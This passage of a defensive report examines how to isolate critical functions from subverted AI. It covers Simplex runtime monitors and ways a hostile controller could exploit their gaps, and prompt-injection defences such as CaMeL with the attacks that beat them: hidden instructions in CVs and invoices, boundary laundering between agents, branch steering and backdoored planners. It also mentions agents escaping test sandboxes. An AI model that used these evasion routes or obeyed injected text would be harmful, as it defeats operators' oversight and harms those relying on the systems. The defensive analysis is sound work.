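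Phan and colleagues list three ways to look one step ahead. Engineers can shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the machine could move in that step, simulate the proposed command for one step, or calculate every state the machine could reach in one step. The cart calculation uses the first method and assumes the worst possible command, so the module doesn't need the AI's proposed command as an input.

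*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The researchers ran nearly 1.2 million simulations of the backup controller from different starting positions and angles. In the states they judged recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path while the backup was bringing it back. The robot can travel 0.05 metres in one control period, so they lowered the limit by that amount, to 0.631 metres.

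The bad controller was a neural network whose training had been deliberately cut short. In simulation on a course with sharp corners, it strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path when it drove alone. With Simplex around it, the largest deviation was 0.936 metres. That met the safety requirement of 1 metre but was well above the predicted 0.681 metres, because the sharp corners created situations that the analysis had not covered. This network was only incompetent, but an attacker who discovered the same gap could look for a corner where the deviation exceeds 1 metre.

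Keeping the robot safe also reduced its average speed on that course from 0.81 to 0.50 m/s, partly because the backup had to stay in control for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch. A later design, described in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), gives the decision module several backup controllers to choose from and calculates the recoverable set to suit the situation. This gives the AI more freedom to act, and the robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

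### S3A and the lesson of Stuxnet

Engineers first used Simplex to run complex control software they could not fully verify. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) adapted it to defend against malware, in response to Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers to damage the motors they ran. The motors normally operated between 807 and 1,210 hertz. In one documented sequence, Stuxnet drove a motor at 1,410 hertz, slowed it to 2 hertz, then sped it up again, while the operators received data showing everything was normal.

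Early Simplex designs ran all three parts as programs on one computer, so an intruder who took over the operating system could also have disabled the backup. Mohan and colleagues followed a later design that puts the backup controller and the decision module on a separate chip between the computer and the machine. Even an intruder with full administrator rights on the computer could then only propose commands. They tested this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart has to balance upright.

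The researchers also gave the decision module a second trigger. The chip timed the main control program, which normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds per cycle, and switched to the backup if the time fell outside 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds. To simulate malware, they added extra arithmetic to the program. Even the smallest addition changed the running time enough to set off the trigger within 5.7 microseconds. By comparison, when they took over the controller and sent the motor its maximum voltage in the most damaging direction, the physical check alone took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to react.

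The timing check would be much less useful against a subverted AI model. A neural network with poisoned weights performs the same multiplications as a clean one and can take exactly as long. Manipulated sensor data doesn't have to change the running time either. The slower physical check still works in both cases, because it depends only on what the machine is about to do.

### A pendulum and a rover

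The most detailed recent test with neural networks is by Nesti, Salamini and colleagues in Pisa (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). They put the AI and the safety functions on a single chip and separated them with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The "rich" domain runs the neural network under Linux. The "safe" domain runs the backup controller and the decision module, reads the sensors they rely on, and drives the motors. Several of the researchers also work for the company that makes CLARE, the hypervisor they used.

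The first test machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. In this test, the rich domain could not reach the sensors or the motor. The safe domain sent the rich domain the pendulum's state (two angles and two speeds) and received a motor command back.

The decision module checked the pendulum every 2 milliseconds and switched to the backup when xᵀPx reached 1. It returned control to the network only when the value fell below 0.1, and the gap between the two thresholds stops the controllers from alternating rapidly. Calculating the value took less than 0.4 microseconds. The full round trip through the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, which in the worst case used almost the entire 4-millisecond control cycle. The module also checked that the network's outputs were up to date, so an attacker could not defeat it just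 by stalling the network.

Nesti and colleagues report a switch to the backup controller after someone pushed the pendulum and the network's response drove it towards instability. The backup then stabilised it. This is good evidence that the mechanism works on real hardware when a network responds badly to a disturbance. The experiment did not test a hostile network, which would choose its commands to get past the check.

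They also left out the one-step prediction, which they acknowledge a guarantee requires, because a bad command could carry the pendulum out of the true recoverable set between two checks. They omitted it because time and computing resources were limited, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true set, and the problem never occurred in their extensive experiments. Those reasons are reasonable when the danger is an occasional mistake, but an attacker would wait until xᵀPx was just below 1 and then send the worst possible command. The margin between the ellipsoid and the boundary of the true set might be large enough to keep the pendulum recoverable after that command, but they did not measure whether it was.

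The second machine was a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, which had to drive along a 20-metre corridor without hitting anything. Nobody can write simple equations for everything that might appear in a corridor, so the decision module used distances instead of an ellipsoid. A LiDAR sensor, which measures distance with laser light, reported the clear space ahead and to both sides every 100 milliseconds. An obstacle in the outermost of three zones around the rover limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the second zone limited it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the innermost zone made the rover stop, and the network could not drive it again until a human operator had acknowledged the stop.

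Nesti and colleagues tested the zones in three ways. They commanded the rover to drive towards an obstacle at close to its top speed, and it stopped in time. They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the module triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. Then they simulated an attack through the rich domain's internet connection by doubling the network's output, which raised the rover's maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more than usual and entered the outer zones several times, but the module limited its speed, and it reached the end of the corridor without a collision or an emergency stop.

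The paper concedes that its simulated attack "might not be a proper cyber-attack". The network was still steering to complete the course, only faster. A hostile controller would steer at the walls, where the protection was weaker. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so the researchers had made the side zones small to avoid constant false stops. They justified this partly by the 1 m/s limit on the network's output, which the simulated attack removed. A safety margin that depends on the untrusted controller behaving well is not independent of that controller, and the successful run at 2 m/s does not show what would happen if an attacker drove the rover sideways into a wall at 3 m/s.

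The rover's safe domain was also more complicated than the pendulum's. It ran a stripped-down version of Linux, standard robotics software and the equipment suppliers' drivers, all of which the operator had to trust. The hypervisor can shut down a misbehaving domain and restore it from a clean copy, but these tests did not cover that feature.

### When nobody can verify the backup

Proving that a backup controller is safe can be difficult. A backup that only has to brake is easy to analyse, but one that has to keep several aircraft apart is not. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for this proof by making the decision module check a complete plan in every cycle. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control.) Their version works as follows:

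1. The AI proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that begins with that command and ends in a condition the machine can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the machine would remain safe throughout, the module stores this plan in place of the old one. If not, or if the calculation takes too long, it keeps the old plan.
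4. The module carries out the next command in the stored plan.

The proof of safety is that the machine starts with a safe plan in storage and the module only ever replaces one safe plan with another, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow. This remains true whatever either controller proposes, even if the attacker controls both.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. Twelve robots on the edge of a circle each had to cross to the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots arrived, staying at least 1.724 units apart when the required minimum was 1.7. They then simulated F-16s whose backup controller used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the decision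 module set to a 1,500-foot minimum, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, with a smallest distance of 1,500.5 feet.

This approach requires trusting the decision module and its model of the machine instead of the backup controller. The module has to simulate the machine's future behavior correctly and finish in time. For the robots, it could account for uncertain measurements and disturbances at about 2 milliseconds per check. The F-16 results provide little evidence about aircraft that behave differently from their model.

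Under these assumptions, an attacker who had taken over both controllers could not cause a crash, but could easily stop the machine from doing its job. If every new plan is unsafe, the module keeps following the old one, and the initial safe plan for the F-16s was to fly in circles forever. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a module could meet their definition of correctness by rejecting every command. They prove separately that the AI keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the other two parts work perfectly, but a subverted AI would not meet that condition.

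### False measurements

All of these designs rely on the decision module receiving accurate data about the machine's state. If an attacker makes the cart's distance sensor overstate distances by 5 metres, the module will wait until the sensor shows 11.6 metres, when the obstacle is only 6.6 metres away. The cart will then hit the obstacle at roughly 6 to 7 m/s, even though the backup controller and the decision module both worked as designed.

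The strongest defence is to give the decision module its own simple sensors. Nesti and colleagues let only the neural network use the rover's camera and based every safety decision on LiDAR distances, which need no AI to interpret. An attacker who fools the network with a doctored image therefore does not fool the decision module. But LiDAR cannot read a red light or distinguish a child from a cardboard box, so the module can enforce only safety rules based on distance.

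Recent work tries to extend this separation to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that now interpret images and instructions for robots. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) divides the robot's software in two. A large model interprets the scene and the task, then sends a short numerical summary to a small module that engineers can verify. The small module also receives simple signals such as LiDAR distances, and it alone produces the final action. A subverted model could influence the small module through the summary, so the verification protects against an attacker only if it covers every summary the large model could send.

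If the safety rules need a richer picture of the world, an AI has to supply it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using foundation models to turn sensor data into an explicit list of objects and relationships, which conventional software can then check against safety rules. The main weakness they identify is that if the model leaves a pedestrian out of the list, the software may apply the rules correctly to a scene without that pedestrian. They want every entry to include information about its source and uncertainty, and they call for research on comparing several sensors. Those measures would help with accidental errors. A subverted model could omit the pedestrian and report high confidence, so comparison with an independent sensor is the most important measure against an attacker.

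Ordinary fault checks offer limited protection against an attacker. Hobbs and colleagues recommend watching for sensors that have failed, stopped updating or reported impossible values. Auto GCAS does not intervene if a system it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. That is sensible for accidental failures, but an attacker who could fake such a failure would disable the protection without tampering with the decision module.

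*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) finds that a common way of certifying these systems violates conditions necessary for the gate's guarantee to hold whatever AI is behind it. Engineers usually assume that the guarantee does hold for any AI, but the paper finds that nobody had stated precisely when this is true. Phan and colleagues assumed that both controllers could observe the full state, and noted that reconstructing it from past measurements is prone to error.

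### Harm that the limits do not describe

A decision module enforces only the limits that somebody wrote down. Mohan and colleagues admit that the commands from Stuxnet, the attack that inspired their work, would have reached the machine if the module had not been monitoring the motors' frequency. Engineers who know about Stuxnet can easily add a frequency limit, but an attacker will look for a kind of damage that the existing limits don't cover.

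Zheng and colleagues call this the "specification bottleneck". Even a familiar rule such as keeping a safe distance is imprecise until someone specifies the conditions, uncertainties and exceptions. Foundation models can help by extracting candidate rules from regulations and accident reports, but Zheng and colleagues insist on checking each rule independently, since a plausible one can leave out an important exception. Some properties cannot be monitored at all, because they depend on hidden physical conditions or take too long to calculate. Fatigue in a boiler's steel may be one example. A subverted model could keep every temperature within its limits and still shorten the boiler's life by heating and cooling it far more often than necessary.

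Longer lists of rules also create problems, because a recovery that is safe in one respect may be dangerous in another. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling. These exceptions are justified, but a hostile controller would have more freedom during them.

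Sabotage can also stay within every safety limit. The heating plant's model could keep all pressures and temperatures in their safe ranges but supply water that is slightly too cool all winter. The decision module would never switch, because nothing dangerous would happen, yet the critical function would have failed for customers. Simplex in its usual form does not address this kind of silent degradation.

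*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing safety filters for vehicles concentrate on collisions, road boundaries and individual manoeuvres. Its filter also checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar check at the heating plant could require the plant to deliver enough heat by a certain hour. This works for goals that engineers can measure and predict, but it also needs a backup that can pursue those goals, and a backup that can only brake a cart safely can't deliver its load.

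An attacker can also exploit the backup's weaknesses. In the 2025 tests by Jäger and colleagues, each switch to the backup limited the delivery robot to 0.5 m/s for at least 12.45 seconds. A hostile controller could keep the robot slow all day by steering towards the edge of the recoverable set whenever it regained control. In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in control permanently after a switch. Phan and colleagues wanted the neural network to regain control, so they retrained it while the backup was in charge and penalised the commands that had caused the switch. Automatic return makes sense when the network has made a mistake, but it gives the attacker another attempt each time if the network has been subverted. In that case, the rover's requirement for human acknowledgement is safer.

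### Tasks with no equations of motion

Simplex works because engineers can predict what a machine will do next and identify a set of states from which a simple controller can save it. They can't do the same for a language model that answers customers, writes work orders or changes settings in a data centre. No formula measures how close a misleading work order is to causing a disaster, and there may be no equivalent of applying the brakes.

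*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) recommends borrowing the robotics approach, but observes that today's foundation-model systems typically have layers of safety checks without the approach's essential parts, which are a certified operating region, a verified fallback and a formal condition for switching to that fallback. A classifier that blocks suspicious outputs cannot replace the recoverable set, because it judges the model's words and not the state of a physical system.

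*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems. A gate examines each proposal and can strictly enforce the rule that no change takes effect without the required approvals. But while the cart's decision module can calculate that 11.6 metres are enough, the gate can only estimate whether a change is harmless. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the engineers have calibrated the checks, and an attacker can keep adjusting a proposal until it passes.

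The separation Zheng and colleagues draw between "capability" and "authority" does carry over. The model may propose anything, but other software decides what takes effect. The researchers regard verifying a general-purpose model's unrestricted behaviour as a distant goal and would focus on the interfaces around it, where engineers can state exact rules. At the heating plant, a rule might let the model draft a work order but never change a boiler setting. Such rules need no equations of motion, but they protect the plant only if the model has no other way to control the boiler.

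## Can critical functions be isolated from a hijacked language model?

A heating plant can block a language model's other routes to the boilers with two of the techniques in NIST's framework. Segmentation puts the model on a part of the network that cannot reach the boiler controllers, much as the hypervisor in Pisa kept the rover's neural network away from its motors. Privilege restriction gives each component only the permissions its task requires, a rule known as the principle of least privilege. A model that drafts work orders needs to read maintenance reports and save drafts, but it does not need a password for the controllers, a general e-mail account or the right to install software.

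Limits that the operator sets in advance apply no matter how the attacker got in or whether the attack is detected. The attacker gains only the model's permissions, so the operator can work out the worst case from the list of them. If the model can access only the drafts folder, the worst case is that all the drafts in it are bad.

The protection depends on the software that enforces the permissions, which security engineers call a reference monitor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites three requirements from a 1972 US Air Force study. A reference monitor must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for engineers to verify. A second language model could not meet the last requirement, so the better designs use ordinary software. Barriers can also fail, and AI agents have already broken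 out of test environments their developers thought were closed.

In practice, operators give agents broad access, because an agent with few permissions can do little work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of excessively broad access to systems, data and tools. The more access an agent has, the more harm an attacker could do by giving it instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) notes that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models at their core, including vulnerability to prompt injection.

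### Why designers assume the model can be hijacked

Databases have a similar problem, but developers know how to solve it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which set the command before the database receives the user's text, so the database cannot interpret that text as a command.

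In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that language models may never have a remedy equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one run of text, and it predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the instructions and the material. If a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

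David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. The NCSC article recommends safeguards that do not rely on a language model and that limit what the whole system can do. It also endorses the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. For example, a model that reads e-mails from strangers should be able to do only what the plant would let a stranger do.

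There is strong evidence against relying on the model's own resistance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from coaxing forbidden content out of a model. The original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, adapted their attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

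Prompt sandwiching, one of the defences, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on the request. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against it as rarely as 1 percent of the time, but attacks adapted to it succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's steps as something the agent had to do before it could complete the user's task, so repeating the task did not help. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, adapted attacks raised the success rate from 2 to 96 percent. Filters that look for suspicious text did little better, though one, PIGuard, held the rate to 71 percent. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario.

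Newer models resist injection better, but repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that the later GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a fixed set without any added protection. They warn against reading this as general immunity, since large tests with adaptive attackers have found successful attacks against every leading model examined. An operator protecting a critical function should assume that an attack will eventually succeed.

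### How CaMeL pays an invoice

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, starts from that assumption. Five of them later worked on the study that broke the 12 defences. CaMeL builds on an idea that the programmer Simon Willison set out in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which is to keep the model that decides what to do away from any text an attacker could have written. It has three parts:

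- The planner, or "privileged" model, sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a complete plan as a short computer program.
- The reader, or "quarantined" model, reads untrusted text and extracts the values that the plan asks for. It has no tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its origin and with who may read it, and applies the operator's policies before each tool call.

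Suppose a manager at the heating plant asks the agent to pay the invoice that the pump supplier e-mailed today. The planner might write this program:

```
email = find_email(sender="pump supplier", date="today")
account, amount = ask_reader("Find the account and amount due", email)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and tags the e-mail as untrusted. It then gives the e-mail to the reader, which returns an account number and an amount. The interpreter tags both values as untrusted too, because they come from the e-mail. Before it runs the last line, it checks whether the plant's payment policy allows a transfer with these values.

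Suppose an attacker has hidden two instructions in the invoice, one to pay a different account and one to forward the manager's mailbox to an outside address. The planner never receives these instructions, but the reader does, and they may hijack it completely. Even then, the reader can't forward the mailbox, because the program contains no such step and nothing the reader returns can add one.

The reader can still return the attacker's account number. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that if a system relies only on separating the two models, an injection cannot add a tool call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. Here the agent would make the payment the manager requested, but to the wrong account. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison acknowledges that his original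 design had this flaw and that he learned of it from CaMeL's developers.

CaMeL's tags and policies are there to close this gap. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, write a suitable payment rule in the notation of temporal logic, which describes what must hold as a program runs:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means "at every point in every possible run". The arrow means "implies", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The rule therefore requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source.

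That rule blocks the fraudulent payment but also the legitimate one, because the real account number arrived in the same e-mail. To make the legitimate payment, the plant could take the account number from its own supplier register and the amount from the purchase order, and use the e-mail only to learn that an invoice has arrived. Otherwise the interpreter has to show the manager the details and ask for approval.

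| What the hidden text tries to do | Planner and reader only | With tags and the payment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the manager's mailbox | Fails, because the plan has no such step | Fails |
| Change the account number | The attacker gets the money | The interpreter blocks the payment or asks the manager |
| Raise the amount | The plant pays too much | The interpreter blocks the payment or asks the manager |
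| Make the reader return no amount | The supplier goes unpaid | The supplier goes unpaid |
| Mislead the manager in a summary | Can succeed | Can succeed |

For a critical function, failing to pay a supplier matters as much as having money stolen. CaMeL can block forbidden actions, but it cannot make a hijacked reader model work correctly. If a plant will run out of fuel unless it pays its supplier on time, it needs a way to pay without relying on that model.

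The design works without detecting the injection, but much of the system has to remain trustworthy: the interpreter, the policies, the planner, the manager's request and the tools whose output the operator trusts. Stored notes should count as untrusted, because if the operator lets the planner read the agent's memory, a poisoned record can directly influence the plan.

### What the protection costs

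AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of these researchers use, simulates an office agent with tools for e-mail, messaging, banking and travel. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases in which an attacker tries to interfere. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an agent without protection, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as the unprotected agent, which makes it more expensive to run.

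A loss of seven percentage points would be modest, but other researchers found a much larger one. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing design, reports running CaMeL's published code on the same benchmark through an adapter. CaMeL again stopped all 629 attacks, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. The adapter and the choice of model may explain part of the difference.

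AgentDojo also suits CaMeL unusually well, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *AgentDyn*). One task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and an agent can predict both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before opening anything. Real work is often less predictable. For example, a shop's website may ask the customer to log in first, then e-mail a one-time code that the agent has to fetch.

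Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks, all of which require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. The researchers also tested two designs less rigid than CaMeL. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions that a language model can update as the work proceeds. DRIFT makes a plan in advance but has a validator that can approve departures from it.

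| Benchmark | Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, as run for *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 30% | 0% |
| | Progent | 61% | 3.8% |
| | SecureClaw | 61% | 0.6% |
| AgentDyn, with GPT-4o | None | 53% | 37.8% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| | Progent | 7% | 1.7% |
| | DRIFT | 30% | 0.8% |

CaMeL's perfect security score on AgentDyn means little because it completed no tasks, and an agent that does nothing is easy to protect. The lack of completed tasks is unsurprising, since CaMeL follows a fixed plan and the benchmark excludes every task a fixed plan can handle. An operator can learn more by sorting the agent's actual jobs by whether their steps are predictable. Paying regular suppliers probably qualifies as predictable, but negotiating a repair with a contractor does not. Limiting an agent to predictable jobs is a deliberate restriction,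 and the researchers whose work Willison summarises in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommend designs that explicitly prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because a planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for anything that might appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice covers the page. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system kept 28 percent of the unprotected agent's performance with one attempt per task, and 57 percent when success in any of five attempts counted. The one-attempt result is more relevant to payments, which an operator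 can't safely retry as they could a spreadsheet edit.

CaMeL reduces task completion less when the planner is a stronger model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent assigns work to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

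The security results also call for caution because researchers have mostly tested these designs against fixed sets of attacks, the method that made the 12 broken defences look good. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company develops security tools for agents, tried an adaptive attack on Progent, using a small open model. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without protection and 4.2 percent with it. They then disguised the malicious action as a step the user had already authorised, so that the model that updates Progent's permissions might allow it. Progent held up, with only 2.6 percent of these attacks succeeding, but the disguise may simply have made the instructions less persuasive to the agent. The protection also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45 to 27 percent and required about 15 times as many model calls.

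A defence that runs outside the model should be harder to beat than a filter, because the attacker has to get a forbidden action past a fixed rule and cannot simply persuade a model to allow it. So far, this expectation is based more on how the defences are designed than on determined attempts to break them.

### When agents give each other instructions

Many organisations now divide work among several agents, and protecting each one separately is not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to a colleague on the messaging service Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to e-mail the applicants' data to an outside address.

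The database agent and the coordinator followed their original plans because their planners never received the planted text. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. An agent treats a request as coming from its user, so the notification agent's planner treated the planted instruction as trusted and wrote a plan with an extra step that sent the data to the attacker.

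Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which it can pass along but cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool.

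Across five models, each tested on 949 attacks, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past CaMeL on each agent used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, the two-compartment messages lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

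At the heating plant, an agent with no access to the boilers is therefore still dangerous if it can send text to an agent that has access. The operator has to trace every path from outside text to a critical action, including paths that run through several agents.

### Harm within the permitted plan

An attacker who can't add a step to an agent's plan may still influence which steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Their plans included a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so they disguised an advertisement on a web page as one. The agent clicked on it and ended up on the attacker's site without departing from its plan. They tried to detect these attacks by comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and by using a second model to check for them, but some attacks got past both.

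Policies are of limited help when an agent uses a mouse, because a click has no fixed meaning. The same click might accept a cookie notice, delete a file or approve a payment, depending on what is under the pointer. Rules are much easier to write for a tool called "send money", which is a good reason to give an agent narrow tools instead of a mouse.

Permitted actions can also carry forbidden content. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that restricts which network services an agent may use but allows e-mail. An injected instruction can then make the agent send out confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL's tags address this case by recording who may read each value, but its developers demonstrated two indirect leaks that the tags do not catch.

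*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) traces one kind of leak to instructions that a program skips. Suppose a program sets a marker to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a confidential contract mentions a penalty. If the contract mentions none, the program never runs the line that would have tagged the marker as confidential. The marker stays at "no" without a tag, which reveals that the contract mentions no penalty. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that rules out such leaks.

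All these designs depend on rules that somebody has to write and update, which CaMeL's developers list among its main limitations. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, finds such policies hard to think through himself and is uneasy about leaving them to ordinary users. If the system asks users for approval instead, people who have to approve dozens of harmless actions a day begin to approve everything, and one careless approval is enough for an attack to succeed.

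Software can check some of the rules before the agent does anything. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's plan into a diagram of all the states the program could pass through, then use an established verification tool to search it for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the planner receives a description of it and tries again. In one of their examples, a security team's policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL alone would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, possibly after hours of work, while their version detects it before the plan starts. Their version can also require that something eventually happens, such as every open incident ticket being resolved or passed on, which CaMeL's step-by-step policies cannot naturally express. To keep the search finite, the diagram includes some runs that could never happen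 in the real program, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Checks of this kind cannot detect labels that were wrong from the start. Most designs trust whatever the user types, but the manager might paste a paragraph from a supplier's e-mail into the request. If an attacker wrote that paragraph, the planner would treat it as the manager's own words. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specified precisely enough how to assign these labels, and they expect real deployments to fail at this step.

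### A planner with a backdoor

CaMeL's guarantees assume that the attacker has not tampered with the planner. Foerster and colleagues state this assumption for their computer agents, and the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues describe as standard excludes attackers who control the model's weights. A backdoor in the planner would be much more serious than one in the reader, since the planner writes the program. A backdoored reader would change little, because CaMeL already treats the reader's output as untrusted.

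Keeping untrusted text away from the planner at least makes the backdoor harder to activate, because the attacker can't plant the trigger in an e-mail or a document. But the user might supply it unknowingly. If the trigger were a company name, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, and the company were the pump supplier, the manager would activate the backdoor by asking the agent to pay the invoice.

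The planner could then write the attacker's account number directly into the program. Nikolaou and colleagues' system trusts values that appear in the program itself, because an honest planner takes them from the user's request. The rule against tainted recipients would therefore allow the payment. The bank tool could still stop it by refusing any account that is missing from the supplier register, whoever proposed it. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupt. The policies likely to do so are those that check the value itself rather than where it came from.

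The plant should therefore protect its most important functions with rules about permitted accounts, amounts and settings, not only rules about where a value came from. It also has to deny the model access to the supplier register. Because the planner writes the whole plan in advance, a person can read it before it runs, but a malicious step may look harmless. *AgentCity* (2026) considers the related case of a backdoored model that turns agreed rules into program code, and concludes that such code could pass the automated checks and still contain hidden malicious logic.

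### When the critical function is the model's judgement

The recruiter's CV system can do harm without any tools, because its function is to produce a score and the hidden line in the CV changes that score. Separating the planner from the reader does not help, because some model still has to read and judge the CV. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such protections cover actions but not text, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks that aim only to produce a misleading summary.

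At the heating plant, a model might read the maintenance reports and rank the boilers in the order the crew should inspect them. A sentence hidden in one report could make a cracked boiler appear sound. The model would return a ranking in the correct format, use no forbidden tool and break no rule about payments or settings. Isolation would protect the bank account and the boiler controls, but the inspection schedule would be wrong. The interpreter could tag the ranking as untrusted and require a person to approve it, but to check it properly, that person would have to read the reports, which is the job the plant gave to the model.

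Even a request as simple as adding a meeting to the calendar if an e-mail proposes one requires untrusted text to cause an action. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks like this the deepest open problem in the field. Nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks an operator can secure.

The plant can still limit how much depends on the model's judgement. It could have the crew inspect every boiler at least once a month and let the model choose only the order. The crew could also inspect any boiler that sets off a pressure alarm, wherever the model ranked it. A hijacked model could then delay an inspection by a few weeks but not cancel it. Even that delay may be too dangerous, and David C advises that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

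## Does running several models protect against the subversion of one?

The heating plant could have three models instead of one read the same maintenance reports, and treat a boiler as urgent if at least two of them rate it urgent. If an attacker has subverted one model, the other two should outvote it, and nobody has to know which one was subverted.

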